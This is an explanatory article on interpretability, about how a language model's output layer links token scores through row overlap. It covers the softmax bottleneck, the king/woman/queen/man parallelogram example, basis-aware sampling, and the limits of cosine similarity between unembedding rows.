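# How a language model's output layer can create false links between tokens

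## From hidden state to token scores: two ways tokens can be linked

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network's final step converts a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, into one score per token. The vocabulary is much longer than the vector, so the tokens have to share its numbers. As a result, two scores can rise and fall together purely because of this conversion. A researcher who sees this may wrongly conclude that the network connected the two tokens in an earlier layer.

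Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the transformer, the standard architecture for these models, as a running sum. Each input token starts out as a vector. Layer after layer, attention blocks add information from earlier positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks add the results of further processing at the same position. The vector that has built up at the last position, after a final rescaling step known as normalization, is the hidden state h. Everything that produces it is the body. What remains is the output head, a matrix W with one row for each token (most papers on the inner workings of language models call it the unembedding matrix). Multiplying the two gives every token's score, its logit:

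z = Wh, so that z_i = w_i · h

Here w_i is the row of token i, and the dot stands for a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change any probability. Centring subtracts the average row from every row, which shifts every logit by the same amount, so it doesn't change the predictions either.

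Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives the dimensions for the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model: 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 768 numbers. The head therefore holds about 38.6 million numbers. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so 50,257 rows cannot all keep clear of each other. (The same shortage limits which probability distributions a model can produce at all, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.)

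### One push reaches many tokens

Suppose that something changes the hidden state by an amount Δh. Multiplication by W is linear, so the logit of token i changes by

Δz_i = w_i · Δh

Xu (2026) uses this relation in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, with one condition. Normalization divides the vector by its own scale, so the formula is exact for a change made before normalization only if the divisor is held at its old value. The main comparisons still held when Xu recomputed the divisor after each change, as a running model does.

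The formula is the same whether Δh comes from a different word in the prompt, a single neuron, fine-tuning of the body, or a vector that a researcher adds by hand. If Δh is a multiple of token A's row, so that Δh = c·w_A, then the logit of another token B changes by c times w_A · w_B. This dot product is the row overlap of the two tokens (some papers use the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both rows to length one). B's logit moves in the same direction as A's if the overlap is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

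For pushes in other directions, this is only a tendency. A push partly along A's row and partly against B's can raise A's logit and lower B's. If changes to the hidden state were equally likely in every direction, the correlation between the changes in the two logits would equal the cosine between the tokens' rows. In a trained network, changes are more common in some directions than others, so the actual correlation also depends on those directions.

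In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the last layer's output at every position. Because no layer follows, the vector can act only through the final normalization and the head, where it raises the logits of tokens whose rows align with it. The best-aligned token was "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Although the vector was added at every position, the probability of "To" rose mainly at the first token of the answer, because the effect of a given change in logits on probability depends on the existing logits. Appending "To" to the original model's prompt recovered about 75% of the vector's accuracy gain. A change at the head can therefore affect later tokens, because the model's layers process each emitted token as input.

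### Telling the two links apart by an edit

Finding out why two logits move together requires an intervention, not just observation. The literature has no settled names for the two kinds of link that an intervention can distinguish. A **head-induced dependency** is a link between two tokens' logits that comes from row overlap and disappears when one removes the overlap but leaves the body unchanged. An **internal dependency** comes from computation in the body and remains after the overlap is removed. The same pair of tokens can have both, in any proportion.

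Head-induced links need not be accidental, because training shapes the rows to reflect a good deal about language. Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, fitted a linear function of each token's row to the logarithm of its average predicted probability. In GPT-2, the fit accounted for about 89% of the variation between tokens. They also found that rows encode how often tokens appear in the training text from very early in training. Two otherwise unrelated words can therefore share part of their rows because both are common.

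*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) computes all pairwise cosines among the same 20,000 tokens in several models and finds that tokens have similar orientations relative to one another across models. For the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, this is true of the output matrix but not the input matrix. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree like this if the overlaps were noise, so the overlaps probably reflect something in the text. Even so, they are properties of the head. If the rows for "cat" and "cats" overlap, anything that promotes "cat" will tend to promote "cats", whether or not the body has computed anything about plurals on that occasion.

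### When the head is also the input table

Changing W while leaving the body unchanged is harder in models with a tied head, where W also serves as the table of input vectors. In GPT-2, for example, one matrix maps tokens into the vector space at the start, and its transpose maps the result back out at the end (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). An untied head has its own matrix. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma as tied, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 and 3 as untied. Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion up.

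Editing a row in a tied model also changes what the body receives whenever that token occurs in the prompt. To keep the body fixed, a researcher must first give the head its own copy of the matrix. It is less clear how much this effect matters in practice. Cho and colleagues edited single rows in the tied GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL without copying the matrix, scaling tokens' probabilities up or down by a factor of up to 20, and saw little disturbance elsewhere. However, their edits followed the direction that carries average probability, and an edit that removes the overlap between two particular tokens might disturb the input side more.

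Tying also affects where the overlaps come from. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrices of a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, after finding the best linear map between them. The tied matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied output matrix and 0.525 with the untied input matrix. They attribute this to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger. So the body of a tied model receives its input as vectors shaped mainly for prediction. An overlap between two rows can then create an internal dependency too, because the body receives two similar vectors and may well process them similarly.

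In an untied model, the input table is a poor guide to which tokens the head links, so finding those links requires examining the head itself. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found clusters such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" among input vectors, but in untied models a token's input vector and its output row were largely at right angles.

### Three tokens in two dimensions

A vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose the rows are A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1). The hidden state starts at (0, 0), so every logit is 0 and every token has probability 0.333. The body then promotes A by moving the hidden state to (2, 0). A's logit rises by 2 and C's stays at 0, but B's rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the body was only promoting A.

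B's logit rose, but its probability fell from 0.333 to 0.284 because A grew faster and took a larger share of the total. The ratio of B's probability to C's rose from 1 to 3.32, while its ratio to A's fell from 1 to 0.45. Whether B's probability rises or falls depends on the size of the push. If the body had moved the hidden state only to (0.4, 0), B's probability would have risen slightly, to 0.338. For small changes, a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As A's probability grows, that average approaches A's own rise and eventually exceeds B's, so B's probability starts to fall.

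Ratios of probabilities are easier to handle because they depend on only two logits. The logarithm of p_i / p_j is z_i − z_j, and a push changes it by (w_i − w_j) · Δh. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that copy activations from one run of a model into another, recommends logit differences partly because they cancel anything that raises both tokens' logits equally. However, overlap with a third token can still affect the difference. In the example, the difference between B and C grew by 1.2 entirely because of B's overlap with A.

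The choice between these measures has changed results in real models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a patching experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, in which the ratio measuring the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. Part of the problem is that when a probability is near 0% or 100%, even a large change in the logit changes it very little. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) calculates that raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22.

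A small change in the logits can also change which token the model predicts. Xu gives the example "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely to come next. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but a far smaller change in their difference can reverse it. In ten open-weight models, Xu changed the hidden state along the directions that the head amplifies least. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predictions changed several times as much on average.

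Probability still helps to distinguish a change specific to the tokens of interest from a shift in scores across the whole vocabulary. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a paper on how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both measures for this reason.

In the two-dimensional example, the body might also add (0, 1) to the hidden state whenever it promotes A, making the hidden state (2, 1). B's logit then rises by 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, but the total alone doesn't show how much comes from the head and how much from the body. We can separate the two by subtracting from B's row the part that lies along A's row, which leaves (0, 0.8), and running the same hidden state through the edited head. B's logit now rises by only 0.8, which is the body's contribution, so the other 1.2 came from the head. If the body had written only (2, 0), B's logit would not have risen at all after the edit.

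| Hidden state | B's row | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of B | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.284 | 3.32 |
| (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2, 2.0, 1 | 0.422 | 2.72 |
| (2, 1) | (0, 0.8) | 2, 0.8, 1 | 0.180 | 0.82 |

This split is harder to measure in a real network. The example separated the two effects exactly because the body's extra write was at right angles to A's row. Suppose instead that when the body promotes A, it also adds B's own row, (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state becomes (2.6, 0.8) and B gains 2.2, of which 1.0 comes from the extra write. The edit leaves only 0.64, because removing the overlap with A also removes part of what the body wrote for B. Using 0.64 as the measure of the internal dependency would therefore understate it by more than a third.

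The write (0, 1) is exactly C's row, so one could equally say that the body links A to C, and that B gains 0.8 because its row overlaps with C's. The link between A and B passes the test for an internal dependency, since it survives the removal of their overlap, but it still depends partly on the head, through the overlap between B and C. C is easy to spot when there are only three tokens, but in GPT-2 small, any given pair has 50,255 other tokens that could play C's role.

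## King, woman, queen, man: distributions the output layer cannot produce

The head can also tie logits together when several rows satisfy a linear equation, because the logits of those tokens then satisfy the same equation for every hidden state. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, illustrate this with a sentence about a jester who must bow first to either a woman or a king. The sentence stops just before the jester's choice, so "king" and "woman" should both be likely, but GPT-2 may rank "queen" second.

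They trace the error to four rows that form a parallelogram:

w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man

Training tends to produce this shape because contexts that favour "queen" over "king" also favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. Taking the dot product of both sides with the hidden state gives the same equation for the logits:

z_king + z_woman = z_queen + z_man

Exponentiating both sides and dividing by the square of softmax's denominator turns this into a statement about probabilities:

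p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

The hidden state cancels out, so the equality holds whatever the earlier layers compute. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.45 each for "king" and "woman" and 0.05 each for "queen" and "man". The product for "king" and "woman" is 0.2025, but the product for "queen" and "man" is 0.0025, so the model cannot produce this distribution. If the four words hold all the probability, "king" and "woman" can't both exceed 0.25. Their product would be above 0.0625, and to match it, "queen" and "man" would have to total more than 0.5, when less than 0.5 is left.

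Suppose each word's row in the output layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for royal and −1 for common, and the second is 1 for male and −1 for female, so the rows are king (1, 1), queen (1, −1), man (−1, 1) and woman (−1, −1). To promote both "king" and "woman", the body adds (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to the hidden state. These cancel, so every logit is 0 and all four words get a probability of 0.25.

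"Queen" has five times its proper probability, although the body promoted only "king" and "woman". An observer might conclude that the body had computed "queen" as a possible answer, perhaps by associating the king with his wife, and search the layers for that step. Chang and McCallum discuss wrong predictions rather than this kind of misreading, but the geometry they describe explains both. Checking row overlaps pair by pair wouldn't help the observer, because the row for "queen" is at right angles to the rows for "king" and "woman".

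### When the parallelogram is only approximate

In a trained model, the equation holds only roughly. Let e be the mismatch, w_king + w_woman − w_queen − w_man. The logarithm of p(king)·p(woman) / (p(queen)·p(man)) equals h · e, so the body can make the two products differ by moving the hidden state h along e. The shorter e is, the further h has to move to make them differ by a given factor.

If each row in the example gets a third number, 0.05 for "king" and "woman" and −0.05 for "queen" and "man", the hidden state (0, 0, 22) produces the desired probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05. But the hidden state has to be very long compared with the rows. Chang and McCallum prove a general bound of this kind. In their example, the mismatch has a length of at most 0.01 and the hidden state at most 20, so the sum of the logits for "king" and "woman" can differ from the sum for "queen" and "man" by at most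 0.2. "King" and "woman" therefore can't both reach a logit of 0.3 while "queen" and "man" stay below 0.2.

In one of their examples, the model partly escapes this constraint. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with the output rows frozen, on sentences that offer a choice between two words, such as Paris and Germany. For a speaker who prefers one of those two places, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033. If the rows for Paris, Germany, France and Berlin formed an exact parallelogram, "Berlin" would need a probability of 0.655, which would push the total above 1. At most 0.029 was left for it, so the product of the probabilities for "Paris" and "Germany" was at least 22 times the product for "France" and "Berlin". The output layer therefore gave the model some freedom to separate the two pairs, yet "France" still ranked above "Germany". The rows may not be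 the only cause of that ranking.

The problem extends beyond analogies. Chang and McCallum's first theorem covers any set of nonzero rows that are linearly dependent (at least one is a sum of multiples of the others) and lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Any such set contains a subset of words whose logits can never all be positive and higher than those of the other words in the set. The simplest case is three rows on a line. The middle word's logit always lies between the logits of the two outer words, so the outer words can never be the top two.

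### Several hidden states for one prediction

If one hidden state can't be close to "king" and "woman" without also being close to "queen" and "man", a natural remedy is to use several. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a design that does this, the mixture of softmaxes. It computes several hidden states from the body's output, applies the same head and softmax to each, and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities.

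In the two-number example, the hidden states (1.44, 1.44) and (−1.44, −1.44) are enough to produce the required distribution. The first gives "king" a probability of about 0.90, the second gives "woman" about 0.90, and both give "queen" and "man" 0.05 each. Averaging the two distributions gives 0.45 for "king" and "woman" and 0.05 for "queen" and "man". Averaging the hidden states before softmax would give (0, 0) again, and so 0.25 for every word.

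Chang and McCallum tested this on their two-choice sentences, with test word pairs that were absent from training. Some sentences offered words from opposite corners of a parallelogram, such as "king" and "woman", and others offered words from neighbouring corners, such as "king" and "queen". Only the opposite corners should cause the geometric problem. The scores are perplexities, which measure how poorly the model predicts the correct word, so lower is better.

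| Words offered | One hidden state | Mixture of three softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| All relations, opposite corners | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| All relations, neighbouring corners | 2.11 | 1.87 |
| Capitals of common countries, opposite | 3.30 | 2.18 |
| Capitals of common countries, neighbouring | 2.42 | 2.26 |
| Family words, opposite | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| Family words, neighbouring | 2.38 | 2.27 |

The results for capitals fit the theory well. The results for family words, such as "king" and "woman", fit less well because the mixture barely helped, even though opposite corners were harder to predict. Perplexity on the family words fell to 2.52 only when the mixture also used earlier positions and layers. Chang and McCallum suspect that these extra inputs let the hidden states move more freely relative to one another.

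On ordinary web text, the gains were small. GPT-2 small's perplexity fell from 18.72 to 18.63 with three softmaxes, and to 18.29 with the full design, which adds extra inputs and lets different parts of the vocabulary use different hidden states. About half of the full design's improvement has little to do with the number of hidden states, because a single softmax with the extra inputs already reached 18.50. In the roughly 10% of contexts where the full design's hidden states were far apart, the training loss improved about three times as much as elsewhere, which is better support for the geometric account.

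In *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution*, Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) found a more efficient remedy that leaves the rows as they are. They use one hidden state to score words that already occur in the prompt and another for the rest of the vocabulary. "King" and "woman" are in the jester sentence and "queen" and "man" aren't, so the model multiplies the two pairs' rows by different hidden states, and the equation between the rows no longer implies the same equation between the logits. When both versions had the extra inputs, this change lowered GPT-2 small's perplexity from 18.74 to 18.48. They also report that the problem was not fully solved in the much larger GPT-3.5.

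### The softmax bottleneck

The parallelogram is a special case, but a limit also follows from the size of the head alone. Yang and colleagues start from a matrix A with one row for each context and one column for each token. Each entry is the logarithm of the true probability of that token in that context. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. Their theorem is that if

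d < rank(A) − 1

then the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context, however powerful its body is.

The proof compares the rank of A with the rank of the model's logits. If the rows of H are the hidden states for all the contexts, the logits are HWᵀ, which has rank at most d because H has d columns. For the model to be right everywhere, its logits must match A, except that each context's logits may be shifted by a constant, since this doesn't change the softmax output. These shifts form a matrix of rank at most one, so they can lower the rank of A by at most one. A perfect model therefore needs logits of rank at least rank(A) − 1, which is greater than d.

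In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues checked the rank limit in GPT-2 XL by collecting the model's log-probabilities over more and more contexts. The rank of these log-probabilities stopped growing at 1,600, the size of the model's hidden state.

The theorem proves that an error exists, but not which tokens it affects. With the four words and rows of two numbers, d is 2, so the theorem applies if the true log-probabilities have rank 4. A third dimension would satisfy the rank condition, but if the rows still formed an exact parallelogram, "king" and "woman" couldn't each get a probability of 0.45. Linear dependencies among particular rows can therefore make some distributions impossible at any hidden size.

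Whether the theorem applies to real language depends on the rank of A, which nobody can measure because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high. "North" is often followed by "Korea" in international news but rarely in a textbook on US history, and they doubt that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all such differences. Their mixture of softmaxes lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, from 57.3 to 54.44 with slightly fewer parameters. That is only indirect evidence for a high rank, and Chang and McCallum cite later work showing that the bottleneck does not fully explain the mixture's gains.

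Other fixes raise the rank without solving the ordering problem. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) passes every logit through the same learned increasing function. This can produce distributions that a plain head can't, but it leaves the logits in the same order, so if "queen" was above "woman" before, it still is afterwards.

Some of the low-rank structure in a model's output must come from a source other than the head. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) finds that low-dimensional structure persists across the logits of longer sequences, whereas the limit set by the head applies to only one next token at a time.

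### Tokens that can never come first

A head can also make it impossible for a particular token to be the model's top choice. This happens when the token's row lies inside the region enclosed by other rows. If we add a fifth word to the two-number example, with the row (0.2, 0.1), its row is a weighted average of the four corners, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so one of the corners will always score at least as high as the fifth word, whatever the body outputs.

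Demeter, Kimmel and Downey showed in 2020 that this can happen to real words, but Finlayson and colleagues, summarizing later work, report that it rarely does. Other rows have to surround the token's row in every direction, which is easy in two dimensions but much harder in hundreds. Where it does happen, an observer could make the opposite mistake and conclude that the body never promotes a token, when in fact the output layer prevents that token from being the top prediction.

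### Using the head to identify possible artefacts

Finlayson and colleagues used the head's limits to test individual tokens while studying how programs choose tokens from a model's output. Programs usually discard every token below some probability threshold and draw at random from the rest. A threshold can't remove a bad token without also removing every good token that is less likely.

After the single word "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 43%. The fragment "Sw" gets 0.22%, more than "will" (0.19%) or "Hanson" (0.17%), although both of those words are better continuations. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" probably scores so well because its row in the head is aligned with the row for "Swift", which would make this a head-induced dependency.

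Their method, basis-aware sampling, assumes that training has found the best possible hidden state for each context. At that point, no small change in the hidden state can reduce the training loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to h is zero. Working out the derivative gives

Wᵀp̂ = Wᵀp*

where p̂ is the model's distribution and p* the true one. Wᵀp is an average of all the rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The model may get individual probabilities wrong, but under this assumption it gets the average row right.

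To test a token, the method looks for a distribution that has the same average row as the model's but gives that token a probability of zero. If there is none, the token's true probability must be above zero, and the method accepts it. If there is one, the token may have a nonzero probability only because of the output layer's limits, so the method rejects it and draws again. A second condition caps each token's probability at a fixed multiple of what the model gave it, which rules out distributions too far from the model's. All the conditions are linear, so a standard optimization program can check them.

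Finlayson and colleagues give an example with three tokens and a hidden state of one number. The output layer's rows are 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model's probabilities are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. If each token's true probability is capped at 1.9 times the model's, the distribution (0, 0.70, 0.30) meets every condition (up to rounding), so the first token might have a true probability of zero. No permitted distribution gives the third token zero. The method therefore rejects a token with a probability of 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17, which no probability threshold could do.

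For "king", "woman", "queen" and "man", the correct distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) and the model's even split have the same average row, (0, 0), so 0.25 each is the best the model can do. A distribution with 0.5 each for "king" and "woman" also has this average, so "queen" may be an artefact. But so does one with 0.5 each for "queen" and "man", which makes "king" just as suspect. If the cap is at least twice the model's probabilities, the method rejects all four words, and if it is lower, the method accepts all four. The method is limited because the head's geometry can show only which probabilities might be artefacts.

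The full test took more than a minute per check with the fastest commercial program they tried. They cut this to about a second by keeping only about 20 of the 700 to 1,200 conditions on the average row, which can make the method reject more tokens but never fewer. They then generated continuations of 5,000 web passages with four sizes of GPT-2 and scored their similarity to human text. At strict settings, where few tokens survive, the method beat the threshold rule it was based on at every size, scoring 89.6 against 87.1 with GPT-2 XL, for example. Results were mixed when each threshold rule used its best-scoring setting and the new method was set to reject the same share of human-written text. Human judges preferred the new method by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another.

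GPT-2 XL's scores rose when Finlayson and colleagues put more of the conditions back, which is the best evidence that the gain came from the head's geometry and not just from a stricter threshold. The method is less reliable on individual tokens. After "Taylor", it rejects "Sw" and keeps "will" and "Hanson", as hoped, but it also rejects "Martin" and "also", which are both possible. After "Donald", it keeps "Glover" but rejects "Sterling", the name of a former basketball team owner. A researcher could use the method to list suspected false links, but would still need to test each one with an intervention.

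### Accurate probabilities for the most likely tokens

None of this shows that the head often distorts a model's leading predictions, and *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. Basri and Jacobs prove bounds showing that even a head with random, untrained rows can give accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for "rather large" values of m, if the probabilities of other tokens need not be accurate. Their experiments on random and trained heads support the bounds. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained head can specify.

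A rough calculation, separate from their proof, shows why random rows work so well. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random rows of length one is typically about 0.036 in absolute value. If "king" and "woman" had such rows and the body set the hidden state to 15 times their sum, both words would get a logit of about 15. The logits of unrelated tokens would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.8. All 50,255 other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would share roughly 1% of the probability, leaving over 49% each for "king" and "woman".

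The same method fails for long lists. With 100 target words, the scatter in the logits of unrelated tokens grows to about 5.4, and more than a hundred of those tokens would have logits above 15. A more careful choice of hidden state can do better, but its d numbers can't control 50,000 logits independently. *neural networks learn bloom filters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar pattern in a small trained network. The network put nearly all the probability on the chosen set of tokens in most trials, but noticeably less in a few.

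This is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which requires the right probability for every token in every context, including tens of thousands of tokens that almost never occur. Most of the unavoidable error can fall on these unlikely tokens, and thresholds remove much of it before anyone reads the text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as only partly limiting models in practice. Unlikely tokens still matter to researchers who compare small changes in their probabilities. One proposed explanation of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, also relies on the bottleneck.

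Groups of related words are the other exception, because training gives them rows that are far from random. Chang and McCallum tested five models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and in all five, the rows of related words were closer to linear dependency than the rows of random groups of the same size. Larger models weren't consistently further from dependency. In GPT-J-6B, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the rows of analogy words were further from it than in GPT-2 small, but the rows of words with similar meanings were closer.

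## Cosine similarity between token vectors as a measure of their link

The cosine between two tokens' rows in the output layer's weight matrix can be used to check for a dependency created by that layer. It can be computed from the weights alone. A high value suggests that the layer will move both logits together, but the cosine also depends partly on properties of the rows that don't affect the model's predictions.

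Suppose we add the same vector c to every row. Token i's logit becomes

(w_i + c) · h = z_i + c · h

The extra term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities, but the rows now point in different directions and have different cosines. The three tokens from the earlier two-dimensional example show how large the change can be:

| Vector added to every row | A | B | C | Cosine of A and B | Logits at hidden state (2, 0) | Probabilities |
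|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.6 | 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.631, 0.284, 0.085 |
| (−0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0.4, −0.4, −1.6 | 0.631, 0.284, 0.085 |
| (−1.2, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.6, 1.2) | (−1.2, 1.4) | 1 | −0.4, −1.2, −2.4 | 0.631, 0.284, 0.085 |

These three heads make identical predictions after any text. Moving the hidden state from (0, 0) to (2, 0) raises B's logit by 1.2 with the original rows but lowers it by 0.4 with the rows below them, so whether B's logit rises or falls depends on c.

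### Any two rows can have a cosine of 1 or −1

A softmax classifier turns its input into a vector, takes the dot product with one vector per label and applies softmax. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers work this way. The working paper *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that, for any softmax classifier and any two labels with different vectors, there is a model that gives the same probabilities for all inputs but has a cosine of −1 between the two vectors, and another that has a cosine of 1.

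The proof consists of the two choices of c in the table. Subtracting the midpoint of the two rows leaves them equal and opposite, so their cosine is −1. The other choice makes A's row half of the difference w_B − w_A and B's row one and a half times that difference. Both rows then point the same way, so their cosine is 1.

The raw dot product is also unreliable, because c can change its sign. So is the distance between rows, since doubling every row and halving every hidden state changes the distances but not the logits. Nielsen gives the example of a cosine of 0.95 between "dog" and "cat". An equivalent model has a cosine of −1 for the same pair, so the 0.95 doesn't show that the two words occur in similar contexts and therefore get similar probabilities. The paper concludes that nobody should use cosines between rows to explain a model's probabilities.

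### Subtracting the average row

Centring removes the effect of c, because adding c to every row also adds it to the average row, and subtracting the average cancels it. In the example, all three heads have the same centred rows, with A at (0.467, −0.6) and B at (0.067, 0.2). The cosine between A and B is −0.55 after centring, compared with 0.6 for the original rows.

The sign changed because a centred row gives a token's logit minus the average logit of the vocabulary. B's logit may rise along with A's but by less than the average. Having only three tokens exaggerates this effect, because centred rows sum to zero and so each row's dot products with the others must add up to a negative number. This constraint still holds with 50,000 tokens, but it hardly matters.

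In a large vocabulary, the greater risk is that a shared component makes unrelated rows look similar. If every row had a cosine of 0.5 with the average row and the rows were otherwise unrelated, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.25. That is about seven times the typical size of the cosine between two random rows in 768 dimensions, so a researcher who checked only one pair might mistake the similarity for a link specific to those two tokens.

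Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, centre the rows of GPT-2 small to find the tokens that best describe each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block, unrelated to the output head). They subtract the average row from each token's row, scale the result to length one, and measure how much of it lies in the directions that the attention head reads or writes. They report that scaling shrinks the vectors of tokens that are hard to interpret, and that centring first preserves statistical properties related to the tokens' probabilities. Scaling first would shrink the shared vector by a different factor in each row, so subtracting one average could no longer remove it.

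Centring removes only what all rows share, so some overlap due to word frequency remains. Cho and colleagues derive that rows encode word frequency approximately along the direction of the average hidden state, with the rows of common tokens extending further that way than those of rare ones. Two rare tokens can therefore still have a positive cosine after centring.

Nielsen also uses five labels whose rows sum to zero to argue that centring is not enough. Three of the rows are P = (−0.9, 0.3), Q = (−1, 0) and R = (−0.9, −0.3), and the other two are (1.4, 1) and (1.4, −1). P and R have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability, because another label scores higher whenever their logits are equal. P and (1.4, 1) can tie for the highest probability, although their cosine is about −0.6. Another of Nielsen's examples has the same problem even though every row has length one.

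These examples show that the centred cosine cannot be used to tell which tokens can share first place, since that also depends on the rows around those tokens' own. They are weaker evidence against using the cosine to measure coupling, because P and R do move together, as their cosine suggests. If the hidden state moves from (0, 0) to (−2, 0), both rise from a probability of 0.20 to 0.31, although neither comes first because Q reaches 0.38.

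### Differences between rows

The shift does not change the difference w_a − w_b, which sets the log ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because c cancels. A change Δh in the hidden state can alter this log ratio by at most the length of w_a − w_b times the length of Δh. If two rows are nearly identical, the body must therefore move the hidden state a long way to separate their tokens' probabilities.

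Testing whether two tokens rise together relative to other tokens requires a reference, which a single difference doesn't provide. The answer can depend on which reference the researcher picks. In the three-token example, A and B have a cosine of −0.55 when measured from the average row. Measured from C's row, the differences are (1, −1) and (0.6, −0.2), with a cosine of 0.89. Both numbers are correct because a push towards A tends to raise B relative to C but lower it relative to the average of all three.

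For small changes in probability, the relevant reference point is the average of the output matrix's rows, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. This average changes with the context, so no single table of cosines can describe how token probabilities move together in every context.

### Weighting the overlap by real hidden states

Measuring how hidden states vary over real text gives a more accurate prediction. Let μ be the average hidden state over that text. Token a's logit differs from its own average by w_a · (h − μ), and the covariance of two logits is the average product of their deviations:

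Cov(z_a, z_b) = E[(w_a · (h − μ)) (w_b · (h − μ))] = w_aᵀ Σ w_b

Here Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each of their d numbers varies and how they vary together. The rows still need centring, because adding c to both would change the result. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two logits gives their correlation:

w_aᵀ Σ w_b / √(w_aᵀ Σ w_a × w_bᵀ Σ w_b)

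If the hidden states vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and cancels out, leaving the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, the cosine can have the opposite sign to the correlation. For example, the centred rows of A and B have a cosine of −0.55, but their centred logits have a correlation of 0.37 if the hidden state's two numbers vary independently and the first has three times the standard deviation of the second.

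Yamagiwa and colleagues make a similar point about a score that other researchers use to compare the weights of two attention heads. The score describes the effect on inputs that vary equally in all directions, but the vectors inside transformers are known to vary more in some directions than in others.

Weighting by Σ also reduces the effect of word frequency. Σ measures deviations from the average hidden state μ, so an overlap along μ counts only to the extent that hidden states vary in that direction. Two rare tokens can both have consistently low logits without those logits rising and falling together.

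The weighted overlap equals the exact covariance of the two logits over the sampled text, but it combines dependencies created by the head with those already present in the body's output. It does so because Σ is the covariance of the body's output. If two rows are at right angles but the body's output always varies along both in the same direction, their cosine is zero but their weighted overlap is positive.

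### The coupling coefficient

A cosine also ignores the lengths of the rows, which affect how far each logit moves. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, define a measure that takes one of these lengths into account, the coupling coefficient:

C(y₁, y₂) = (y₁ · y₂) / |y₁|²

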